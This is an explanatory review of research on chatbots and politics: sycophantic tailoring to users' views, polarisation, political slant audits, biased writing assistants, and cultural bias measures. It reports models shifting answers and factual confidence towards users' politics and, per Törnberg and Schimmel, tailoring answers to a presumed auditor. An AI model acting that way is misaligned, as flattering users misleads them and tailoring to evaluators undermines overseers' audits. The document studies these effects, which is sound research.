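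Chatbots also adapt to the user's views on Brazilian politics. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) collected 47,376 ratings from 21 models on 56 pairs of opposing statements. Without information about the user, 20 of the models leaned left, some only slightly. When the researchers described the user as right-wing, every model moved right, and most ended up right of centre. The shifts were largest on the economy and security and smallest on democratic institutions, corruption and justice. Model size explained only about 4% of the differences between models.

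Most of the Brazilian shifts were larger for right-wing users than for left-wing ones, but this does not necessarily mean the models flatter the right more. They started on the left, so they had further to move, and the right-wing statements may have been more strongly worded.

In all these tests, the researchers gave the model the user's politics or a politically loaded question. *AI Pandering* used longer conversations in which the user never named a political identity. Bisbee and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play five kinds of user, from the far left to the populist right, in three tones. These simulated users argued with ChatGPT-4o and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting position in 60–90% of conversations. This figure needs some caution because the simulated user was trying to persuade the chatbot and also decided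 when it had succeeded.

The factual questions at the end of each conversation are more informative. When the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election, ChatGPT gave a clear "no" after about 60–70% of conversations with the most conservative users, but after more than 85% of those with centrists and liberals. Its other answers usually hedged, for example by mentioning "concerns" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no to practically everyone, and it gave all groups the same explanation of global warming. Sycophancy therefore seems to affect the model's emphasis and confidence more than the facts it states when its training leaves little room for doubt.

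Bisbee and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit, since their simulated users argued more clearly and consistently than most people do. They also looked for the same behaviour in 7,674 political conversations with real users from WildChat, most of which were brief. They scored each side's vocabulary from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). When a user's score rose by 1, ChatGPT's rose by about 0.32. Repeating a user's words can be simple courtesy, and the models were older ones (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), but this is still the best evidence here that some adaptation occurs outside experiments.

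### Whether users end up further apart

A sycophantic chatbot can still bring people closer together. Suppose a left-wing user is at 10 on a 100-point scale and a right-wing user is at 90, so they are 80 points apart. Each then moves a tenth of the way towards the position in the chatbot's answer.

| Answers to the two users | Their new positions | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to both | 14 and 86 | 72 |
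| 30 and 70 | 12 and 88 | 76 |
| 10 and 90 | 10 and 90 | 80 |
| 0 and 100 | 9 and 91 | 82 |

The chatbot in the second row is clearly sycophantic, because its answers to the users differ by 40 points. It still narrows the gap between the users, because each answer is more moderate than the person who receives it, but it leaves them 4 points further apart than the neutral chatbot in the first row does. It therefore polarises users compared with a neutral chatbot, but not compared with no chatbot.

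John Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, fits the second row. Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and social beliefs to test how popular chatbots steer political conversations. All of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. On average, chatbots that knew a user's politics still pushed hardliners on both sides towards more moderate positions.

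Burn-Murdoch's analysis is important evidence against the idea that tailoring must polarise. It is consistent with the audits, which found that chatbots' answers move towards the user's opinions, because he found that the answers usually stop short of the most extreme users' positions. But his analysis started from existing survey responses, so it shows the direction in which chatbots push users, not how far real people's opinions moved or how long the change lasted.

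The arithmetic also assumes that people move towards the answer they read. An answer that agrees with them might instead make them more certain, or push them beyond their original position, as Sunstein feared would happen in like-minded groups. Fu and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI made extreme attitudes more extreme and users more confident in biased views.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) provides evidence on the third step from a randomised experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. The researchers varied the bias of the information and how flattering the chatbot's tone was. Biased information strongly affected attitudes to the policy, and flattery had a smaller but significant effect of its own. Participants who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both, so the effects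 may be weaker on familiar issues such as abortion.

*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether ordinary chatbots leave people with false beliefs. It surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election and found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. In separate randomised trials, 2,858 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell in both groups, and the changes were almost the same size whether people used a chatbot or a search engine. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

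If chatbots routinely confirmed users' misconceptions, the chatbot group should have learned less. However, the AI Security Institute used short sessions and measured accuracy rather than polarisation. People can become better informed and still disagree more about what to do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also cites research suggesting that people who learn from a model's summaries may gain shallower knowledge than those who search the web.

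### Chatbots built to reduce polarisation

Other trials test chatbots designed to bring people together. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, randomly assigned 811 Americans to a treatment or control group and instructed GPT-4o to move those in the treatment group towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale on support for Ukraine. After a conversation of up to six minutes, opinion polarisation was about 20 percentage points lower than in the control group. The difference was still significant a month later among the 70% who returned, but most measures of affective polarisation hardly changed.

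The control group also talked to a chatbot, which had instructions to validate their opinions and strengthen their confidence. The trial is therefore useful for comparing a moderating chatbot with a deliberately sycophantic one. However, the 20 points may overstate the benefit over having no conversation, because the control chatbot could have entrenched people's views.

In a second trial with 838 people, Walter compared a chatbot with paid human persuaders and a written list of the same arguments about immigration. Polarisation fell by roughly 10 percentage points in all three groups, with no significant difference between them, so the arguments may matter more than the technology. The trial had no untreated group and excluded people who started at the midpoint, so some of the fall could be ordinary fluctuation in answers.

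*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that changed participants' feelings but not their opinions. The researchers assigned each of 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue. The comparison group talked to a chatbot that posed as a supporter of their own party and agreed with them, which is close to how a sycophantic chatbot would behave.

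Before the conversations, people rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other on average. Compared with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points, mainly by making them warmer towards the other party. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly by making them cooler towards their own party. Almost all the effects had disappeared a month or more later. Participants also found these unexpected conversations less satisfying, so training a model on user ratings could discourage such answers.

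A chatbot that argues back can also help, though not reliably. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view, either with a chatbot or in an essay. People who defended their own view against a chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than those who did so in an essay. The chatbot had no such advantage for people who argued against their own view. With both tasks combined, it did not reduce affective polarisation more than writing an essay, but only 58 people wrote essays, so the trial could have missed a modest difference.

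These trials used real people, but their chatbots had special instructions. The trials show that chatbots can reduce polarisation, at least briefly, but not that the products people use every day are doing so.

### What a long-term field test would need to measure

A direct test would follow real users of ordinary chatbots for months and randomly switch memory off for some of them, to isolate its effect. A third group that used a search engine instead would help show whether chatbots polarise users more than other ways of finding information do. The study should include new users, because turning memory off for someone with years of history may not undo its earlier influence, just as switching away from X's algorithm did not reverse the opinions of its established users.

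Researchers would need to measure each step separately:

- **What the model infers.** They could ask the chatbot to describe each user's politics, then compare its description with the user's own.
- **How its answers change.** They could put the same political questions through each person's account and a blank one, and score the differences in facts, sources, confidence and recommendations. They would also need to record how often users raise politics, and exclude views they had asked for.
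- **What happens to the user.** Surveys before, during and after the trial should cover opinions on named issues, confidence in them, factual knowledge, and separate ratings of each party.
- **Whether the sides separate.** The analysis should compare the full distributions of opinion and report changes for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately.

The study would need about 25,000 people with memory on and 25,000 with it off to have an 80% chance of detecting that memory widens the gap between two equally large camps by 0.05 standard deviations, using a 5% significance test. This assumes that researchers measure opinions only at the end. Measuring them at the start as well would reduce the number to about 9,000 in each group, if people's first and last answers had a correlation of 0.8. A trial with a few hundred people could detect a large effect, but it could easily miss a smaller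 one that matters across a billion users.

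## Political slant in AI answers and its effect on opinion

A chatbot that gave every user the same answers would not be sycophantic, but it could still favour one political side. Political slant is a model's average lean towards one side. This average depends on the conditions of questioning, so they need to be stated. Suppose a model's answers score −3 (left) for left-wing users, +1 (right) for right-wing users and −2 for users it knows nothing about. Its slant is −2 if every user is anonymous, −1 if half are known to be left-wing and half right-wing, and 0 if a quarter are known to be left-wing and the rest right-wing.

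### Accuracy, framing, refusal and requests

A correct answer can please one political side without being slanted. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) lists six economic beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists. They include the belief that rent control brings benefits, which is associated with the left, and the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, which is associated with the right. A model that rejects both matches that consensus, but it would look right-wing on a test that covered only rent control.

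A text can be accurate and still have a slant. A history of a strike might open with the workers' pay or with the disruption to the city, and every sentence in either version could be true. The two versions differ in framing, which is the choice of words, order and emphasis. Tests that record only which position a model takes will miss this slant.

Refusals need a separate count because a model may refuse some users more than others. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, recorded refusals and positions separately in 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about one of five topics, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with other users. If a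 researcher excluded refusals, Claude's average score on abortion would come almost entirely from conversations with strongly conservative users.

A stance taken on request is not in itself a political lean. A model that writes a persuasive essay against gun control when asked shows a lean only if it writes a weaker essay, or none, when asked to argue the opposite case.

### Questionnaires and survey comparisons

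Researchers gave ChatGPT political questionnaires soon after its release, and its answers leaned left, according to Rozado's *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024). The most widely used questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a list of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified 36 of the statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing. On their scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), someone who ticked "agree" every time would score +0.26. Models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, according to Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*. This tendency would push scores to the right, so it can't explain why most models score on the left.

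A model's political lean on a questionnaire may not carry over to other tasks. Timoneda cites an audit in which 25 of 26 models fell in the test's left-libertarian quadrant, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, by contrast, AI agents debated one another in simulated chatrooms, and the conservative agents' shifts in opinion suggested a liberal bias that conventional tests had not detected.

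A model's political score is easier to interpret when the model is compared with real voters. In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues made this comparison with OpinionQA, a test built from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They used the Wasserstein distance to compare models' answers with those of different groups, and found that leading models' answers were closer to those of educated, liberal respondents than to those of the general public.

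A model can be closer to one party than the other and still represent both poorly. Suppose a question has four ordered answers. Democrats split 40%, 35%, 15% and 10% across them, Republicans split 10%, 15%, 35% and 40%, and a model always picks the first. The model is on average 0.95 steps from the Democrats and 2.05 from the Republicans, or 0.32 and 0.68 after division by the three steps of the scale. The model therefore counts as closer to Democrats on this question, even though 60% of them gave a different answer.

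### Paired prompts and user ratings

AI companies have moved away from multiple-choice tests towards requests that resemble ordinary use. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic approached from five angles that ran from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 then scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

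- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user had not asked for that
- refusing without a valid reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal prompts reduced the objectivity of answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of political answers.

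Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 prompt pairs. Each pair contains the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Separate scores covered refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing views.

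Claude was both the grader and one of the models compared, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders had agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the largest disagreement was over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only described the issue as complex, whereas Claude marked such pairs down. A model's score therefore depends partly on whether the grader treats a bland answer as a fair one.

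Anthropic reported results from the same test in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish the best models. The test also consists mainly of single questions about American politics, so it can't show how models behave in longer conversations or in other countries.

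Paired prompts and questionnaires can rank the same models in opposite orders. Llama 4 Maverick had the mildest left lean of the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel gave the Political Compass Test, at −0.42, but it came last for even-handedness in Anthropic's paired-prompt test. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned further left, scoring between −1.10 and −1.18, but treated opposing requests far more equally. The different set-ups may explain some of this, since Anthropic tested Claude and Llama with their system prompts and Törnberg and Schimmel used none. But a model can also choose left-wing answers on a questionnaire and write equally good essays for both sides.

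Researchers also measure slant by asking users to rate AI answers. Political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral to users, who also trusted those answers more. User ratings capture framing that a questionnaire would miss, but they can also change when the model does not. DiGiuseppe and Robison showed some people a short message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. Both Democrats and Republicans who saw it were more likely to call the chatbot biased against their side.

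### How answers change with the person asking

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether the left lean usually found in AI answers comes from the model alone. In April 2026 they put 1,643 questions to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, Pew's Political Typology quiz and the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA. When the models had no information about the asker, all six leaned left on all three sets of questions. Their answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on 57–63% of the 1,540 survey questions with data for both parties, and on 75–82% of the 293 that divided the parties most.

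The researchers then repeated 587 of the questions under six conditions, which brought the total to 30,990 responses. Only an opening sentence changed between conditions, for example to "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table shows the results for the 500 most partisan survey questions. The last column comes from a follow-up on 30 questions, in which the models also predicted which answer the asker wanted.

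| Asker | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats | Model says the asker wants the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the asker was a conservative Republican, the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six crossed into the right half of the scale. The sixth, GPT-4o, moved right from −1.12 to −0.50 but stayed in the left half.

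The shift was much smaller for a progressive Democrat. Measured in Wasserstein distance, answers moved an average of 0.081 towards Republicans for the conservative asker and 0.010 towards Democrats for the progressive one, a ratio of about eight to one. The ratio was smaller when measured by the share of questions on which a model was closer to the asker's party, which rose by 28–62 points for the conservative and 10–17 points for the progressive. The models also had less room to move left. A model already closer to Democrats on 75% of questions can gain at most 25 points, so the asymmetry does not prove that models have a stronger tendency to tailor answers to conservatives.

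Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models were already adjusting their answers to suit a presumed asker. When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the 353 responses named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher barely changed their answers. If the models infer that such people want left-leaning answers, part of the slant recorded in an audit is sycophancy towards the auditor.

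The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. A model's account of what the asker wants may not reflect how it produces its answers, and a model's own lean might lead it to describe the asker as sharing that lean. Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that models with a stronger left lean moved further right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. With only six models, that falls just short of significance at the 5% level. And because the shift is measured from each model's starting point, models that start further left would tend to show larger shifts even if their answers to conservatives were unrelated to their starting points.

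Some of their results suggest that the lean towards Democrats is not just tailored to academic researchers. On the 30 most partisan questions, introducing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved answers away from Democrats by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. If the lean were mainly tailored to researchers, the first two descriptions should have removed much more of it.

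The experiment therefore shows that the models lean left when given no information about the asker, but it doesn't show that they have a single "true" position, because any opening sentence, or the lack of one, suggests some kind of person. An average over the people who actually use a model would be more useful. For an audience split evenly between progressive Democrats and conservative Republicans, the results above imply that a model would be closer to Democrats on between 50% and 68% of the partisan questions, compared with 70–77% in the standard test. Real audiences also include many moderates, and many users never mention their politics. The comparison covers only American parties, and their supporters' views may have changed since the survey answers were collected between 2017 and 2021.

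### Experiments with deliberately biased systems

The strongest evidence that slant can change opinions comes from systems that researchers biased on purpose. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early example in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue for that side.

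Members of the same team later published two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in *Science Advances*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words, all favourable to testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. People who wrote with the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not account for the whole change. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text.

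In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and did not move among people who wrote without it. Most participants considered the suggestions balanced. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference.

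Warnings worked better in an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with GPT-4.1. The model was instructed to talk them out of it truthfully. Without a warning, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. Among people who had read the most strongly worded warning that the model was biased against their own party, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. These people also wrote more and argued back more. The autocomplete warnings might have failed because someone drafting an essay has nobody to argue with. The wording may matter too, since a warning about bias in general had less effect than one about bias against the reader's party. Warnings can also do harm, as in this experiment, where they made a truthful correction less effective.

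A system may still influence people who have learned to trust it less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found that labelling a chatbot as sycophantic reduced users' trust in it but did not reliably reduce its effect on how they judged their own conflicts with other people.

AI summaries in search engines can have a similar influence on users who only read them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) examined summaries that stressed either benefits or harms, placed above or among search results on four debated topics. People who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its position than people who saw none did. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page.

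### An ordinary chatbot's history summaries

Those experiments show how a biased system could affect opinions. The best evidence on ordinary systems comes from *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read either Wikipedia's account or a factually accurate GPT-4o summary of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

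| Summary | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing on request | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing on request | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The summaries with no political instructions moved opinion about half as much as the deliberately liberal ones. An effect of 0.14 standard deviations would put the average reader of GPT-4o's version to the left of about 56% of Wikipedia readers, if opinions followed a bell curve.

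The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the others. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the ordinary summaries had no significant effect on any group. The comparison also uses Wikipedia as its baseline, and Wikipedia has its own critics. It shows that GPT-4o's version left readers with more liberal views than Wikipedia's did, but not how far either version was from a neutral account.

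The choice of events probably made an effect easier to find. The sociologist Daniel Karell explains in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that the team chose little-known events and would have expected no effect for one like the September 11 attacks, on which people already have firm opinions. Karell also suggests in *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) that small effects could compound among people who often use chatbots for facts. The experiment did not test this, and it measured opinions immediately after people finished reading.

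### Why a shared slant need not polarise

If everyone uses systems with the same slant, their opinions may shift without moving apart. Suppose each person moves 10% of the way from their own position, x, to a single point, c:

new position = 0.9x + 0.1c

The average opinion also moves 10% of the way to c. Everyone's distance from the average shrinks to 0.9 of what it was. Variance uses squared distances, so it falls to 0.9² = 0.81 of its old value, a drop of 19%. This is true wherever c is, even for a model at the far left of the scale. The Esteban–Ray index would fall by 10%, while the bimodality coefficient would not change because it does not depend on how far apart opinions are.

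The result depends on everyone moving towards the same point. The table starts with two equal groups at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale.

| Who moves 10% of the way | Left camp | Right camp | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Everyone, towards 20 | 29 | 65 | 47 | 36 |
| Only the left camp, towards 20 | 29 | 70 | 49.5 | 41 |
| Left camp towards 20, right camp towards 80 | 29 | 71 | 50 | 42 |

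In the history experiment, liberal and conservative summaries may have affected polarisation differently. Liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points, which shifts average opinion but leaves the gap between the groups almost unchanged. Conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives, which would widen the gap.

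The last row of the table could become more realistic if each camp adopts its own AI products. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. Many pairs were very similar, but where they diverged, Grokipedia's articles tended to be further right. Accusations of bias could speed up this sorting. The warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. President Trump has already issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

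### Whether convergence is good or bad

Moving people towards a common position makes compromise easier and responds to Sunstein's original worry that citizens would have too little in common. If that position is also correct, as in the case of the economic misconceptions, people become better informed too.

Convergence on a model's answer can make individuals more accurate even when the model is wrong. Suppose people estimate a quantity whose true value is 50. Their estimates average exactly 50, with a variance of 400, until a model that answers 60 moves each estimate 10% of the way towards its answer. The average rises to 51 and the variance falls to 324. The average squared error, which is the variance plus the squared error of the average, falls from 400 to 325. Most people are now closer to the truth, but the group's average is too high by 1. This is a problem for juries, markets and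 elections because they rely on individual errors cancelling out, which doesn't happen when the errors come from the same model.

Many political questions have no correct answer for opinions to converge on, and a small shift in opinion can decide a vote on them. Suppose opinions on a proposal follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and everyone above 50 votes in favour. The vote is tied. If a model shifts everyone's opinion 10% of the way to 30, the proposal loses by about 54% to 46%, even though the average opinion has moved only 2 points. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the same concern, that many people using one biased model could change a whole population's position on a policy.

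A shift of a few points may fade within weeks or disappear among other influences, and neither the autocomplete nor the history experiment lasted long enough to rule this out. Schools, newspapers and broadcasters have also always pulled people towards common positions, but readers usually know which way a newspaper leans and can allow for it. Most people who wrote with the biased assistant did not notice that it leaned, and those who knew moved just as far. Convergence is therefore easier to defend on questions of fact that people can check for themselves than on close questions of value, where a company's training choices could change the outcome without voters knowing.

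## Cultural bias and how it is measured

A chatbot could treat the political left and right alike and still favour some cultures over others. Suppose a woman in Lagos asks it to help plan her wedding. It might advise her to put her own wishes ahead of her family's, which fits some countries' values better than others'. It might not know about *aso ebi*, the matching cloth that guests often wear at Nigerian celebrations. If she hasn't said where she lives, it might plan an American wedding with a rehearsal dinner. If she says she is Nigerian, it might plan a wedding with drums and village elders, even though she wants a hotel and a DJ.

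These mistakes are different forms of cultural bias: values closer to those of some populations than others, missing knowledge, a cultural default (the culture a model assumes or picks when the request names none), and stereotyped portrayal. A model can pass a test for one form and fail a test for another.

### Passing one test and failing another

Tests of values usually rely on questionnaires. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a survey based on the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on dimensions such as individualism. The models included GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the researchers named no culture, most of the models scored closest to the United States.

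Cultural bias can be measured with knowledge tests, which have right and wrong answers. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) sorts its questions by the language in which the knowledge originated. Of 108 questions with Japanese-language origins, GPT-5 got 79 wrong and Qwen3-235B got 101 wrong. These figures are slightly too high because the automatic marking rejected some correct answers. Models did better on questions based on English articles or on knowledge that had spread into English. But obscure subjects are less likely to have an English article, so questions on subjects without one may simply be harder.

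A model can also have the right knowledge and not use it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, although pumpkins in Japan are usually green. Naming the culture in the request greatly improved models' results on cultural tasks, so the models already had much of the knowledge. But it also made their open-ended writing more uniform and stereotyped. A test would therefore miss the wrong default answers if it always named the culture, and scoring only factual accuracy would miss the stereotypes.

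*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that models could work out a user's culture from clues in a conversation but still fail to take it into account in their answers.

### Placing a model on a map of values

The best-known survey method uses a map devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones.

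Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put five OpenAI models on this map. They worked as follows:

1. They took the ten questions behind the map from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, with 393,536 sets of answers collected between 2005 and 2022. The questions cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities children should learn.
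2. They standardised each answer by subtracting the survey average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a ten-point question would not outweigh a three-point one.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the answers that capture the most variation between people. The first two sums, PC1 and PC2, became the axes after rescaling: x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.
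4. They averaged people's positions within each of 107 countries and territories to get one point per country.
5. They told each model "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", asked it the same ten questions in English, and applied the same weights to its answers. For all but the oldest model, they repeated this with ten versions of the instruction and averaged the results.
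6. They measured the straight-line distance between the model and each country:

distance = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 units) and Andorra (0.21), and furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). Its average distance from a country was 2.42. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they differed more on the traditional–secular axis. Overall, they were closest to English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe.

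The map's two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so a model can have the same position as Finland and still answer individual questions differently from Finns. The other early approach compares a model with a country one question at a time, as OpinionQA does for groups of Americans. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) introduced a dataset for this, GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center with the answers people gave in each country.

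Telling a model to be "an average human being" also gives it a role. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, varied that role by giving five open-weight models 234 occupations, such as "an average human being working as an accountant". Accounting, insurance and security jobs moved the answers towards secular values, while religious jobs moved them towards traditional ones. But the answers for most fields of work stayed on the self-expression side, near Protestant Europe, so the Western lean does not depend on leaving the occupation unspecified.

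### How much of a position is noise

A model's answers can change when it gets the same question twice, or when someone rewords the instruction. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured both kinds of variation in twelve models, using the same ten questions. They asked each question ten times with identical wording, and then with 30 different instructions (ten wordings in each of three tones, which were neutral, friendly and combative). For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

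NSR = (s_seed + s_prompt) / s_models

The three terms are the standard deviations of the answer across identical requests (s_seed), of the answer across instructions (s_prompt), and of the average answer across the twelve models (s_models). When the ratio exceeds 1, the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

Three of the 120 model–question pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Of the remaining 117, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1, and the highest was 5.56. Larger models also produced noisy pairs. GPT-4o exceeded the limit of 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini exceeded it on only two.

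Whether the ratio of noise to the difference between models exceeds the limit of 1 depends partly on how Nguyen and Ahmad combine the two kinds of noise. Suppose a model's answers to a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 0.3 between identical requests and 0.5 between instructions, while the models differ by 0.6. Adding the two standard deviations gives a ratio of 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33, which is too noisy. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the usual way to combine them is √(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.58, which lowers the ratio to 0.97. Nguyen and Ahmad chose addition as a cautious upper bound.

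The "signal" in this formula is the spread between models, not between countries. A high ratio therefore means that researchers can't reliably tell one model's answer from another's, though they may still be able to tell the models from a distant country. For example, if every model gave nearly the same Western answer, s_models would be tiny and the ratio would be high, even though all the models were clearly far from Jordan.

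Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, about as much as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study. Qwen2.5-3B moved the least, by no more than 0.11. Repeating the whole procedure also changes a model's position. Nguyen and Ahmad placed GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18), which is 0.45 units from the reference position they took from Tao and colleagues, (3.35, 0.50). That gap is more than twice the distance between GPT-4o and Finland.

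The models Nguyen and Ahmad tested still leaned Western, but only in a looser sense. Ten of the twelve answered enough questions to appear on the map, and all ten, including four from Chinese developers, landed in its self-expression half. That half also contains countries such as Uruguay, so landing there is much weaker evidence of a Western lean than being close to Finland. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English, which may have favoured values common in English-speaking countries.

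The other two models are missing from the map because Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the one on national pride. This is a serious weakness in the method, because the questions that best separate cultures are also those that developers are most likely to train models to avoid.

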